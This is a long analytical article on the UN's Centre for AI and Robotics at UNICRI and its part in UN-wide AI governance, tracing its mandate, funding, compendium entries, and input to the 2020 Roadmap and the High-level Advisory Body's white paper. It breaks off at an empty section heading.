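# The UNICRI Centre for AI and Robotics in UN-wide discussions of AI governance

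## What the Centre is and how the UN coordinates its work on AI

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics is a United Nations office in The Hague. It works on artificial intelligence (AI) in policing, the courts and prisons, and on how criminals and terrorists may misuse the technology. The Centre belongs to the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), a research and training body headquartered in Turin, Italy.

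Many UN organisations work on AI, and none is in charge of it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for information and communication technologies, runs the AI for Good summits. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, has taken the lead on the ethics of AI. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) studies military AI, and the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) deals with terrorism. Several committees try to keep this work consistent, and the Secretary-General has added his own initiatives, including a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation in 2020 and a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. The Centre has no power to make rules, so any influence it has on the outcomes comes from its expertise and its access to the other organisations' meetings.

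### UNICRI's mandate

UNICRI's mandate dates from a resolution of 30 July 1965, in which the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) asked the Secretary-General to open a trust fund to expand the UN's work on "social defence", an older name for crime prevention and the treatment of offenders. The institute opened in Rome in 1968 as the United Nations Social Defence Research Institute. It got its present name and a more permanent governing structure in May 1989, when ECOSOC adopted the *Statute of the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute* (1989).

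According to its *Mission and Statute*, UNICRI's mandate is to help governments, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations "to formulate and implement improved policies" on crime prevention and justice. It does this through research, training, technical cooperation and advice. It takes its priorities from the Commission on Crime Prevention and Criminal Justice, the UN's intergovernmental body on crime.

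A Board of Trustees approves UNICRI's work programme and budget proposal, and reports to ECOSOC through the same commission. Seven trustees are elected and, according to UNICRI's *Governing Body*, serve in a personal capacity for up to two five-year terms; four more sit ex officio. UNICRI has no assembly of states that could adopt a treaty or a standard. UNESCO does, which is how its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI won the backing of 193 member states in November 2021. UNICRI can write guidance, train people to use it and invite governments to discuss it, but governments have no obligation to UNICRI to follow it.

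The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) surveys what UN bodies already have that could be used to govern AI. It lists UNICRI among the bodies with "instruments" that directly address AI, alongside UNICEF, the World Health Organization, the UN Development Programme and the Department of Economic and Social Affairs. It also cites a 2022 policy framework on police use of facial recognition, which UNICRI wrote with the World Economic Forum, the international police organisation INTERPOL and the Dutch police. But the white paper uses "instrument" for anything from binding treaties to technical standards and policy guidance, and explicitly disclaims any legal classification. UNICRI's inclusion is evidence that it has produced something relevant, but not that anyone has to follow it.

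Leif Villadsen, then Acting Director of UNICRI, told ECOSOC in June 2025 that the institute was "a bridge between knowledge and action". In UNICRI's *Briefing by the Acting Director* (2025), he reported more than 30 publications over two years, and 112 training and similar activities that reached almost 6,000 practitioners. These figures cover the whole institute and measure its output, not how much policy changed as a result. On the same day, ECOSOC adopted a resolution that, according to UNICRI's summary (2025), encourages all UN entities to make full use of the institute's expertise. The resolution could do little more than encourage this, because other UN bodies are not obliged to consult UNICRI.

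### From a programme to a Centre

The Centre began as a programme on AI and robotics, but UNICRI's own texts give different years for its start. An older UNICRI page puts the launch in 2015. IISD (2017), a think tank that reports on UN sustainable development work, gave 2014, based on a UNICRI press release. A profile of the Centre's head in Diplomat Magazine (2025) also says he started the programme in 2014. The earliest event on UNICRI's list dates from October 2015, so the programme may have begun work in 2014 and first appeared in public the following year.

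Those first events hardly dealt with policing. UNICRI took AI to the UN General Assembly in October 2015 under the heading of international security, and a month later to the annual conference of the states that belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, where it returned in 2016. The recordings of its General Assembly events have titles about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and UNICRI seems to have first taken up AI as one more dangerous technology. There were also courses for journalists at the Clingendael institute in the Netherlands in March 2016 and at the University of Cambridge in February 2017. The Cambridge course also included security professionals.

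On 29 September 2016, UNICRI's Director, Cindy J. Smith, announced at the General Assembly that the institute was opening what she called the first centre on AI and robotics in the UN system. She said it would aim to improve understanding of the "risk-benefit duality" of these technologies, especially among policymakers. According to IISD, Smith and the Dutch ambassador Johan van der Werff signed the host country agreement on 7 September 2017, and UNICRI dates the Centre's opening to that month. The Dutch foreign ministry, the city of The Hague and UNICRI held a formal launch at the Peace Palace on 10 July 2019, where, according to UNICRI (2019), guests discussed the Centre's work since 2017.

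The Centre's focus narrowed between 2016 and 2019. The 2016 plan was for an international resource on AI and robotics in general, covering legal, ethical and social concerns. By its 2019 launch, the Centre described its field as AI "from the perspective of crime, justice and security". This was much closer to UNICRI's mandate, and it left the general questions of AI governance to others at about the time the rest of the UN was taking them up.

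Irakli Beridze heads the Centre and started the programme that preceded it. He has stayed while UNICRI's directors have changed. According to Diplomat Magazine, he also belongs to task forces and working groups that advise governments and international organisations. A personal membership is not a seat for UNICRI, although the two can be hard to separate in practice.

### Money, remit and the police toolkit

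UNICRI is funded entirely by voluntary contributions, as Villadsen said in his 2025 briefing. ECOSOC cited this in a resolution that June when it appealed to member states for money. At the Centre's launch in 2019, UNICRI named three supporters: the Dutch foreign ministry, the city of The Hague and a company, 1QB Information Technologies. The European Union later paid for the police toolkit, and in 2026 UNICRI announced a project to train schoolteachers in AI literacy under a grant programme of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

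The Centre's size is unclear because UNICRI gives neither a staff number nor a budget in its current description. The funding model suggests, though this is an inference, that the Centre is drawn towards work a donor can recognise as a product, such as a toolkit or a training course. Spending months commenting on drafts in inter-agency committees has no natural sponsor.

The present remit, as UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026) sets it out, has two halves. One is the use of AI by the authorities, to promote public safety and reduce crime. The other is harm, either because criminals misuse AI or because legitimate users apply it without proper safeguards. The priority areas follow from this:

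- malicious use of AI by criminals and terrorist groups, and possible counter-measures
- deepfakes, meaning voice or video that someone has generated or manipulated with AI
- responsible AI innovation in law enforcement
- policy frameworks for facial recognition
- pilot AI applications for criminal investigations, especially into the sexual exploitation of children online
- AI in cybersecurity, in counter-terrorism, and in the administration of courts and prisons

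Nearly all of these concern a particular use of AI by a particular kind of user. None addresses the questions that have dominated general debates on AI governance, such as how states should supervise the most capable models or share the technology's benefits. The Centre falls under a similarly specific strategic priority, one of five that UNICRI lists in its programme for 2023–2026, which is to promote the responsible use of new technologies "to address crime and exploitation".

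The Centre's main product for police forces is the Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement, which it made with INTERPOL. In *The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI)*, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), a network for building cyber capacity that UNICRI joined in March 2024, describes the toolkit as a collection of practical resources. They apply to any police use of AI and to every stage of a system's life, including the decision to acquire it and its day-to-day use. The Centre's AI for Safer Children project, a partnership with the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates, offers investigators an online platform and specialised training in using AI against child sexual abuse.

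The toolkit has led to follow-up work for longer than most documents of its kind. UNICRI and INTERPOL held their fourth global meeting on responsible AI for law enforcement in Singapore in February 2024, and they also have a follow-on project. UNICRI's *Toolkit for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation in Law Enforcement*, a running list of related news, includes an April 2026 entry on a new report about transparency and public trust. In UNICRI's *Statement from UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute* (2025), a contribution to preparations for that year's Internet Governance Forum, a representative said that the Centre was "taking a leading role in global discussions" on AI in law enforcement. This is the institute's own assessment. The partnership with INTERPOL supports it somewhat within policing, but a leading role there is little evidence of the Centre's role in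 the UN's wider discussions.

### The Chief Executives Board and its working group on AI

UN agencies such as ITU and UNESCO have their own member states, governing bodies and budgets, so a common UN position on AI needs their agreement. The highest forum for reaching that agreement is the Chief Executives Board, which the Secretary-General chairs and which brings together the heads of 31 UN organisations. Two committees prepare the Board's work. The High-level Committee on Management handles the UN's internal administration, including how UN staff use AI, and the High-level Committee on Programmes handles external policy.

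The programme committee had been discussing AI since 2017. In October 2020 it decided to create the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, led by ITU and UNESCO, and in March 2021 it approved the group's terms of reference. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)* lists the group's four tasks: exchanging information within the UN, strengthening the UN's own capacity, complementing existing efforts, and helping UN bodies cooperate in building capacity in member states. The group coordinates this work and drafts texts, which gain authority when the committee and then the board adopt them.

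The group has drafted two notable texts. The first was a set of ten ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI, which the board endorsed in September 2022. The second was the white paper, which the two high-level committees jointly requested in October 2023. For the paper, the group sent a questionnaire to 57 UN bodies, received 45 replies and interviewed ten of the respondents. It shared early findings with the co-chairs of the High-level Advisory Body on AI that December. The programme committee approved the finished paper in March 2024, and the board later endorsed it.

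Bodies under the programme committee are meant to be temporary, and in October 2024 the committee extended the group's mandate by only twelve months. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025) records that the committee ended the mandate at its October 2025 session in Vienna, while members strongly supported turning the group into a stand-alone mechanism. They supported this because the General Assembly had just asked the Secretary-General to draw on the group's capacities in supporting a new international scientific panel on AI and a new global dialogue on AI governance.

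The group therefore continues outside the committee. ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* puts its membership at over 50 entities, up from over 40 at the time of the white paper, with ITU and UNESCO as its joint secretariat. The group also meets regularly with a newer subgroup on AI that follows up the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that states adopted in 2024. According to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025), these joint meetings help channel the UN system's contributions into the processes the Compact started.

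UNICRI probably belongs to the group, but there appears to be no public list of members to confirm it. The best evidence is the white paper's methodological annex, which names UNICRI among the 45 bodies that answered the questionnaire. Answering does not prove membership, however, since the group may well have surveyed some non-members. It wrote to 57 bodies at a time when it had "over 40" members. An earlier description of the group, UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a workstream on justice, which would be the obvious place for the Centre, but names no body as its leader.

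UNICRI is less visible in the programme committee itself. It is not listed among the participants of the Vienna session, although two other UN research or training bodies are, the UN University and the UN System Staff College. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), with which UNICRI works closely, attended and presented a common UN approach to transnational organised crime, whose concerns included the growing criminal use of AI. One attendance list is thin evidence, but it is consistent with UNODC representing the crime field at that level.

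UNICRI does work with the group's leaders in other ways. According to ITU, UNICRI co-signed a joint statement on protecting children in the context of AI, which ITU drafted with UNICEF and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. Signing such a statement does not require membership of the working group. Even if UNICRI is a member, its reply to the 2023 questionnaire is the only contribution to the group's work that the public documents clearly attribute to it.

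## The Centre at the AI for Good summits and in the UN's inventory of AI work

ITU's AI for Good summits began in 2017, and UNICRI has been a partner since at least 2018. Researchers, companies, governments and UN bodies meet there to discuss uses of AI that could serve the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims that UN member states have set for 2030. The summit is a forum for dialogue rather than negotiation between states, and it did not devote a day to governance until May 2024. In *Key findings on the state of global AI Governance*, the programme chair, Reinhard Scholl, describes that day's purpose as moving from principles to practical frameworks.

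A UN body that partners with the summit gets a chance to speak there, a seat at a separate UN Partners Meeting, and a chapter in the compendium, ITU's recurring inventory of UN work on AI. The compendium is the most useful evidence of the three because it records, over several years, what UNICRI chose to tell the rest of the UN about the Centre.

### The partners' meetings and the compendium

The compendium grew out of a meeting on 16 May 2018, during that year's summit, where ITU and 32 partner bodies, including UNICRI, discussed their roles in AI. Many of them then wrote two-page reports on their own work, and ITU published 27 of these, including its own, as *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2018* (2018). That September, the partners discussed the collection with some outside experts at a two-hour roundtable in New York and agreed to share it with all members of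 the Chief Executives Board. By 2019 there were 37 partners and 36 reports. According to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2019* (2019), the partners agreed to share the new edition with the board as well, and to make it public.

UNICRI could therefore reach the heads of the UN's organisations two years before the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI existed. However, it had only a couple of pages in a long volume, and an agreement to circulate a document does not show that anyone acted on it.

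The inventory has grown a great deal since then:

| Edition | Contributing bodies | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | no total given |
| 2019 | 36 | about 150 |
| 2020 | 36 | about 260 |
| 2021 | 40 | 226 |
| 2022 | 40 | 281 |
| 2023 | 47 | 408 |
| 2024 | 53 | 729 |

The 2019 total in the table is an estimate, calculated from the increase of "almost 75%" reported in ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2020* (2020). The 2021 figures come from UN Innovation Network's *UN Activities on Artificial Intelligence*, which appears to describe the 2021 edition but does not name it. UNICRI still has a chapter in the latest volume, ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024).

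### The Centre's part in AI for Good

ITU named UNICRI among the partners that met in 2018 and 2019, and included it in the partnership's list for 2020. ITU's short accounts of the meetings do not record who said what.

When the pandemic moved the 2020 summit online, UNICRI planned a webinar on the AI for Good platform, with ITU as its partner. It was to cover how police could use AI responsibly to protect children from violence, exploitation and abuse. In the inventory's 2020 edition, the webinar was still a concept note and had no date, so the entry is evidence only that UNICRI intended to hold it.

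Child protection was also the Centre's subject at the summit. In ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2023* (2024), UNICRI included AI for Good in a list of events that it had "presented and attended" to promote its AI for Safer Children project. The list in the 2022 edition (2023) did not include the summit, so the 2023 entry probably refers to the July 2023 summit, which by ITU's count drew 2,500 people in person and 10,000 online. It is unclear from the list whether UNICRI gave a talk there or only attended.

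An AI for Good video, *Saving children with AI*, is about the same project. Its description mentions more than 80 AI tools, about the number in UNICRI's 2023 entry, so the video probably dates from about then or later. Finding abused children is probably the least contested use of AI by police, and it suits a summit about beneficial applications much better than, say, facial recognition.

The 2023 edition also suggests that UNICRI belongs to the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. In it, ITU wrote that all the contributing bodies were partners of AI for Good "and members of" the group. This is better evidence than UNICRI's reply to the white paper questionnaire, but it is not quite conclusive, because ITU had written "or members" in the previous edition.

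### From general statements to named projects

UNICRI's 2018 entry discussed AI and crime in general terms. It described how police might use AI to monitor criminal and terrorist networks or to predict crime, and how robots might respond to bomb threats. The risks it listed were biased algorithms, decisions that nobody can explain, loss of privacy, criminal misuse, and mass unemployment leading to migration and crime. UNICRI wrote that there was no dedicated international discussion of these matters for law enforcement, and that the Centre would provide a platform for one. Apart from the Centre's founding, the entry named no project, event or publication.

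A year later UNICRI could list four events:

- a workshop on AI and national security, held in Shanghai in December with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies
- a high-level meeting at UN headquarters on 2 April 2019, with INTERPOL and the missions of Georgia, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates
- a hackathon in The Hague on 16 June 2019, where more than 150 programmers worked on ways to detect deepfakes and other manipulated videos
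- the second global meeting with INTERPOL on AI for law enforcement, in Singapore in July 2019

The 2019 entry also described the Centre's work with technical partners, other UN bodies and member states to develop and pilot AI tools against corruption, human trafficking, child abuse material, terrorist financing, smuggling and illegal fishing.

By 2020 the entry had grown to seven activities and nine plans. Six of the activities were events, including the Centre's own launch ceremony, and the seventh was a training course in Dubai on AI for judges. The plans included workshops for Africa and Latin America, a report with the European police agency Europol on criminal uses of AI, and the INTERPOL toolkit. That year's form also included a question about whether each project was driven by an organisation's membership or by its secretariat. UNICRI marked 15 of its 16 items, all except the toolkit,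 as "secretariat-driven", which presumably means that the Centre's programme came mainly from UNICRI's own staff rather than from governments.

The 2022 entry had only four items: the toolkit, AI for Safer Children, research on AI and counter-terrorism, and a framework for police use of facial recognition. But all four were sustained projects with partners, start dates and outputs, and UNICRI marked the first three as carried over from 2021.

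The technical plans of 2019 had mostly disappeared by then. UNICRI had followed the hackathon with a workshop in November 2019, partly to continue work on the winning design, but neither the 2022 nor the 2023 entry includes a deepfake detector or tools against illegal fishing or terrorist financing. AI for Safer Children, which UNICRI listed in 2020 as a proposed software project, became a platform where police can find and compare tools made by others. The Centre seems to have moved from building AI to advising police on how to choose and use it. This role is more realistic for a small office, and the difficulties UNICRI reported help explain the change.

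The 2023 entry gives the fullest figures. By the end of that year, the child-protection platform had over 570 registered users from 107 countries, and the Centre had held nine training courses for 24 countries. The courses reached 1,446 participants, but 1,000 of them came from the Zimbabwe Republic Police, so the numbers from other countries were fairly small. Fifteen police agencies had tested the toolkit, and agencies in five countries had taken part in the pilot of the facial recognition framework.

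UNICRI's 2023 entry also listed future work, including material to teach children, parents and caregivers about AI. UNICRI's *New! AI Literacy for Parents and Children* (2024) announced that the Centre had started such a project in September 2024 with a grant from The Walt Disney Company. The entries can therefore be a fair guide to what the Centre will do next, at least when a donor funds the work.

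### The difficulties UNICRI reported

Public trust in police use of AI is listed as a problem in every entry from 2019 to 2023 whose list of difficulties is known. In 2020 UNICRI called trust and compliance with human rights its "primary challenges". It cited recent privacy violations by companies that supplied facial recognition to police, concerns about accuracy and racial discrimination, and the protests after the killing of George Floyd in the United States. In 2022 it added that police agencies make the distrust worse because they are not used to telling the public what technology they use. The agencies in the facial recognition pilot recognised that they had the most room to improve on transparency.

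The practical obstacles are more specific to the Centre. In 2019, UNICRI worried that its pilot tools might "only remain in pilot phase". A year later, it explained that one cause was the difficulty of getting data. Tools for criminal investigations need data from such investigations, which is often sensitive, legally protected or part of an open case. A UN institute conducts no investigations, so it depends entirely on what police forces can share. This may be why UNICRI stopped listing most of its technical pilots, though it did not say so.

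From 2022 the emphasis moved to governance. UNICRI cited the lack of a global framework for AI, rules written mainly in the global north, and large differences in technical capability between police forces. It found that even the few agencies in the facial recognition pilot followed very different procedures. In 2023 it also reported that stakeholders across the Centre's work varied in how much time and money they would commit, which made it hard to balance participation among regions and groups.

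Some of UNICRI's "lessons learned" are less convincing. Those for AI for Safer Children nearly all state what the project "should" do, such as target poorer countries or take a bottom-up approach. These are sensible aims, but UNICRI does not explain what in the project led to them, and most are worded identically in 2022 and 2023.

### What the entries can and cannot prove

Each body writes its own chapter. ITU describes its editing as harmonising and formatting the submissions, and some errors remain. The 2020 edition dates the second INTERPOL meeting to July 2020, a year after it took place. UNICRI's 2022 entry dates the start of AI for Safer Children to 2019, although the project was still a concept note in the 2020 edition and UNICRI's *AI for safer children* gives 2020. The entries also give different starting dates for the Centre's predecessor programme, as do UNICRI's other texts.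 Each error is minor, but they suggest that nobody checks the entries closely against earlier editions.

The inventory also repeats old text. UNICRI marked its counter-terrorism research as finished in 2023, yet the description still listed a report on human rights as forthcoming, in the same words as the year before. When a body sends no update, ITU reprints its previous chapter, as it did for seven bodies in the 2023 edition.

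This makes the rising totals hard to interpret. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) presents the increase from 406 projects in 2023 (408 in the compendium itself) to 729 in 2024 as a sign of the "rapid integration of AI" across the UN. Some of the increase surely reflects this, but UNICRI's count fell from 16 items in 2020 to four in 2022, even as its work became more substantial, because it stopped listing each meeting separately. The count rose to five in 2023 when UNICRI added "Operation of the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics", which it marked as new to the compendium although the Centre had been open for six years. Two of the other four projects were already complete. A project in the compendium can be a webinar, a report, a piece of software or an entire office, so the number of projects is a poor measure of the amount of work and does not measure its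 effect.

The inventory's format allows for better evidence than UNICRI provides. In the 2018 edition, the organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests reported that a new machine-learning system detected about 10 to 15 per cent more events than the old one, with a similar share of false alarms. UNICRI's figures are for users, trainees, meetings and survey responses. The 2023 entry does not give figures for how many investigations involved police use of a tool from the child-protection platform, or how many agencies changed a policy because of the toolkit. Some of this information would be difficult to collect because police seldom publish it, but without it the entries show that the Centre was busy without establishing how much influence it had.

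ITU has always described the compendium as a tool for collaboration, not an exhaustive inventory, but its results on this measure are also mixed. The share of projects that involve another UN body fell from almost 40 per cent in the 2022 edition to about a third in 2023, though changes in reporting may account for part of the drop. In January 2025, after seven years of listing projects, the UN Chief Executives Board still warned that UN agencies risked duplicating their efforts if their AI activities remained "siloed" (UNSCEB, 2025).

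The Centre does work with other UN bodies, but mostly within its own field. Its UN partners for the four projects of 2022 were UNOCT, the UN human rights office, UNICEF, the UN police and the UN's information technology office. ITU and UNESCO, which lead the working group, were not partners in any of them. UNICRI named both as partners a year later, but only in the general item about running the Centre.

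## The Centre's input to the 2020 Roadmap and to the High-level Advisory Body on AI

UNICRI helped prepare the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation of June 2020, as one of many participants in two expert groups. The Roadmap proposed an advisory body on AI with UN organisations among its members. When the Secretary-General formed the Advisory Body in October 2023, he instead appointed individual experts, none of them from UNICRI. The only documented link between the Centre and the Advisory Body is the white paper, which the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI wrote on behalf of the whole UN system.

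### From the High-level Panel to the Roadmap

In July 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation to propose how governments, companies, civil society and international organisations could work together on digital technology. Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, a founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, co-chaired the Panel, and its 20 members served in a personal capacity. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Report of the UN Secretary-General’s High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, the Panel consulted widely, including with the community around the Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy.

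Much of the Panel's June 2019 report concerned internet access, inclusion and cooperation in general, but the Panel also made a recommendation on AI. It wanted designers to build autonomous systems so that people could explain the systems' decisions and be held accountable for their use. Audits and certification schemes would check that systems met engineering and ethical standards, and no one should leave life-and-death decisions to machines.

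The United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020) describes how the UN followed up on the Panel's recommendations. The UN contacted its member states and over 300 organisations, and more than 100 sent feedback, some of them offering to lead or join discussions. Fabrizio Hochschild, a special adviser to the Secretary-General, then coordinated eight online round tables. A few "champions" led each group, and a larger number of "key constituents" took part. The groups discussed how to put the recommendations into practice and supplied input for the Secretary-General's report.

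The round tables therefore came late in the process, after the Panel had chosen the subjects. The final text was the Secretary-General's, and he wrote that he had carefully considered the groups' advice. Participants could influence the Roadmap through that advice but had no vote on it.

ITU's undated biography of Beridze calls him a member of the "UN High-level panel for digital cooperation", but he was not one of the Panel's 20 members. The biography probably refers to the round tables, which included UNICRI.

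### UNICRI at the round tables

UNICRI's *Report of the Secretary-General Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020) states that the institute "contributed to the preparation of the Roadmap" through the Centre, but does not describe the contribution. The Roadmap's annex supports the claim that UNICRI contributed, listing it as a key constituent of two round tables, one on AI and the other on digital trust and security. The annex names only institutions, so the claim that the Centre was involved relies on UNICRI's own account, though no other part of UNICRI would have been an obvious choice for the AI round table.

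That group's champions were the governments of Finland and France, UNESCO, the UN's data initiative Global Pulse, Hochschild's office and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. UNICRI was one of its 47 key constituents, along with nine governments, ITU, Microsoft and the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. The security group had 32 key constituents, and its champions included the Netherlands, the Centre's host country.

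UNICRI was the only UN crime body in the round table on AI, although the Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate also took part. UNODC joined the round table on security but not the one on AI. If anyone in the AI group raised policing, it may well have been UNICRI, but there appears to be no public record of what UNICRI told either group.

Other participants described their contributions in slightly more detail. ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace, reported that it had written a paper for the Panel in 2018 and had given "substantive inputs" to three round tables, including both of UNICRI's. UNICRI published one sentence about its contribution and left the Roadmap out of its compendium entry for 2020. Perhaps it considered the contribution minor, or did not count advice to the Secretary-General's office as a project.

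Beridze's comment on the Roadmap also does little to clarify the Centre's input. It is known from a paraphrase in *UN seeks cooperation on digital technologies* (Eliot, 2020), a short note for a legal technology publication. Beridze reportedly pointed out that the Roadmap emphasised the enormous benefits of AI but also its potential to "compromise the safety and agency of the public at large". He seems to have been summarising the Roadmap, in which the Secretary-General had written that AI could "significantly compromise the safety and agency of users worldwide". Eliot did not attribute any part of the Roadmap to the Centre.

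### The Roadmap's text and the Centre's subjects

The Roadmap addresses the Centre's concerns in several places, but mostly in passing. Without a record of the discussions, the Centre's influence can be judged only by comparing its concerns with the Roadmap's text.

The chapter on AI gives two examples of danger: autonomous weapons that could kill without human intervention, and deepfakes, which people had already used to influence public opinion. The Centre could have suggested deepfakes, which were the subject of its 2019 hackathon, but they were also in the news, and any other participant could have suggested them.

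The same chapter identifies three gaps in international work on AI. Developing countries were largely absent from the most prominent forums. There were over 160 sets of principles on AI ethics and governance, but no common platform to bring them together. Public authorities needed more expertise to oversee AI or to use it well. The Secretary-General cited UNESCO's work on ethics as a response to the first gap and ITU's AI for Good summit as a response to the third. He did not mention UNICRI or the lack of an international discussion about AI in law enforcement, a gap that UNICRI had described in 2018.

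The Secretary-General discussed police use of AI under human rights instead. He wrote that surveillance technologies, including facial recognition, could be effective tools for law enforcement if used in line with human rights law. He also warned of arbitrary arrests, threats to peaceful protest and the misidentification of minorities, and called for legislation and safeguards. This is very close to the Centre's position. But the round table on digital human rights was not one of UNICRI's. The UN human rights office led it with South Korea, the European Union and the campaign group Access Now, and its participants included Amnesty International. These leaders and participants had at least as much reason as UNICRI to raise police use of AI.

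Two other passages cover subjects the Centre works on, but do not connect them to AI. The introduction discusses online child sexual abuse and reports that a United States clearing house received 70 million pieces of abuse material in 2019. It calls for technology companies to scan for such material more thoroughly and commends two existing partnerships. It does not mention the Centre's AI for Safer Children project, which was still being planned. The chapter on trust and security covers cyberattacks and terrorists' use of the internet, but not the criminal or terrorist use of AI, which was already central to the Centre's remit.

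The Roadmap's action plan assigned work to several UN bodies. The human rights office was to write UN-wide guidance on assessing the effects of new technologies, and ITU and the UN Development Programme were to lead a joint facility for digital training. UNICRI received no task and is named only in the annex. The Centre was present in the discussions and the Roadmap covers subjects it works on, but all of the text could have been written without its participation.

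### An advisory body of individuals

The most important proposal on AI was the advisory body. The Secretary-General wanted it to guide him and the international community, and he intended it to include member states, companies, academic institutions, civil society groups and "relevant United Nations entities". The body could also have shared good practice and publicised the work of other UN organisations. UNICRI would have been a plausible member, although about ten other UN offices and agencies had taken part in the same round table.

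The Secretary-General formed the Advisory Body in October 2023, more than three years after the 2020 Roadmap. By then the rapid spread of generative AI had moved AI governance much higher on the political agenda. The body's composition had also changed from the original plan. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and all served in a personal capacity. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a Spanish government official, and James Manyika, a Google executive. Neither Beridze nor anyone else from UNICRI was a member.

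The change in the advisory body's design matters more than the absence of one person. Under the 2020 plan, UN bodies could have spoken for their own fields from inside, but in 2023 they had to address the Advisory Body from outside, like companies and campaign groups.

The Advisory Body published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in December 2023, setting out seven functions that international institutions would need to perform. These included regularly assessing where AI was heading, making national rules compatible, setting common safety standards and widening access to the technology. The most demanding were monitoring risks and coordinating responses to emergencies, and holding those who broke agreed norms accountable.

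The Advisory Body then held a consultation on the report. At least one organisation, the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, published its comments. There appears to be no published submission from UNICRI and no public sign of a separate consultation with the Centre. The Centre may still have given its views informally, since UN officials often talk without leaving a public record, but there is no separate input to assess.

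The final report followed in September 2024 with seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a policy dialogue on AI governance, to meet twice a year
- an exchange for AI standards
- a network for building countries' capacity
- a global fund for AI
- a global framework for AI data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

None of these institutions is specific to crime or policing. The Centre's concerns could come up in several of them, especially in the work on standards and capacity, but the recommendations did not create an obvious place for the Centre.

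### The white paper as the collective route

The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination describes the white paper as a "system-wide contribution" to the Advisory Body's work. UNICRI answered the questionnaire behind the paper, so it had a small part in informing the Advisory Body.

The working group began its research in early October 2023 with a review of existing proposals for international AI institutions. At the same time, it sent out the questionnaire, which asked UN bodies about their legal and policy instruments, their institutional functions and the lessons of their governance work. The ten follow-up interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. The group chose bodies to interview partly because they already had instruments specifically on AI, as UNICRI did, and partly for how detailed and relevant their replies were. It did not name the ten, so it is unclear whether UNICRI was among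 them.

In their replies, 37 of the 45 UN bodies said they used AI or were exploring it, and about three quarters of those 37 had internal rules or guidance. Most respondents put biased data, discrimination and a widening digital divide among the three risks the UN should tackle first. Nearly all wanted the UN to prioritize building the capacity of public administrations.

The group also counted over 50 laws and other instruments that applied to AI or to a related field such as data protection. It drew two main lessons for new institutions. First, the agencies for nuclear energy, aviation and shipping, which many people had proposed as models, work in fields where states broadly agree on what safety requires and inspectors can examine a reactor or an aircraft. With AI, states still disagree about safety thresholds, and the systems are widely dispersed and sometimes open-source. Second, agreement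 is easier to reach on a specific problem, as with the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. The group saw similar potential in guidance for particular sectors and uses of AI.

Most of the references to UNICRI support this second argument, for sector-specific guidance. The group listed UNICRI among the bodies whose instruments address the particular needs of their sectors, and used police facial recognition as an example of guidance on a single use of AI. It also wrote that law enforcement bodies in particular sought guidance from UNICRI and UNOCT on responding to evolving threats.

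The white paper's most striking claim is that "some Member States" were considering adopting the facial recognition framework into national legislation. If a state did so, a text from a small UN office would gain legal force that UNICRI could never give it. But the white paper does not name the states, and a state that is considering a law may never pass it. The white paper also gives the same figure as the compendium for the number of police agencies that had tested the toolkit. Both statements probably come from UNICRI's own reply to the questionnaire, in which case they do not independently confirm its influence.

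An annex to the white paper lists four UNICRI publications among the UN's instruments:

- the toolkit for responsible AI innovation in law enforcement
- the policy framework on facial recognition
- *Algorithms and Terrorism*, a report with UNOCT on how terrorists might misuse AI
- an overview, also with UNOCT, of using AI to counter terrorism online in South and South-East Asia

Four entries is a respectable number for a small institute, given that UNICEF has eight, but being listed is not a strong endorsement, because the working group compiled the list from what UN bodies submitted and stated that it had not assessed the instruments' quality.

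In the white paper, the group advised the UN to present its existing instruments as a combined "toolbox", hire more AI experts, connect its databases on AI policy and provide "sandboxes" in which countries and others could test ways of assessing AI risks. The recommendations do not mention UNICRI, although the Centre's publications would presumably belong in the toolbox. The recommendations came from the whole group, and there is no evidence that UNICRI proposed any of them.

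Even the white paper's own influence on the Advisory Body is hard to establish. The co-chairs received its early findings only in the month the interim report appeared, and the working group cited that report in the finished paper, so either group could have taken ideas from the other. For example, the working group studied the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and concluded that independent expert assessments make international agreement easier, and the Advisory Body later recommended a similar scientific panel for AI. But the interim report had already called for regular assessments of AI, and outside researchers had been discussing the climate panel as a model since before the white paper existed. Tracing the proposal to one of 45 questionnaires would be speculation.

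### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

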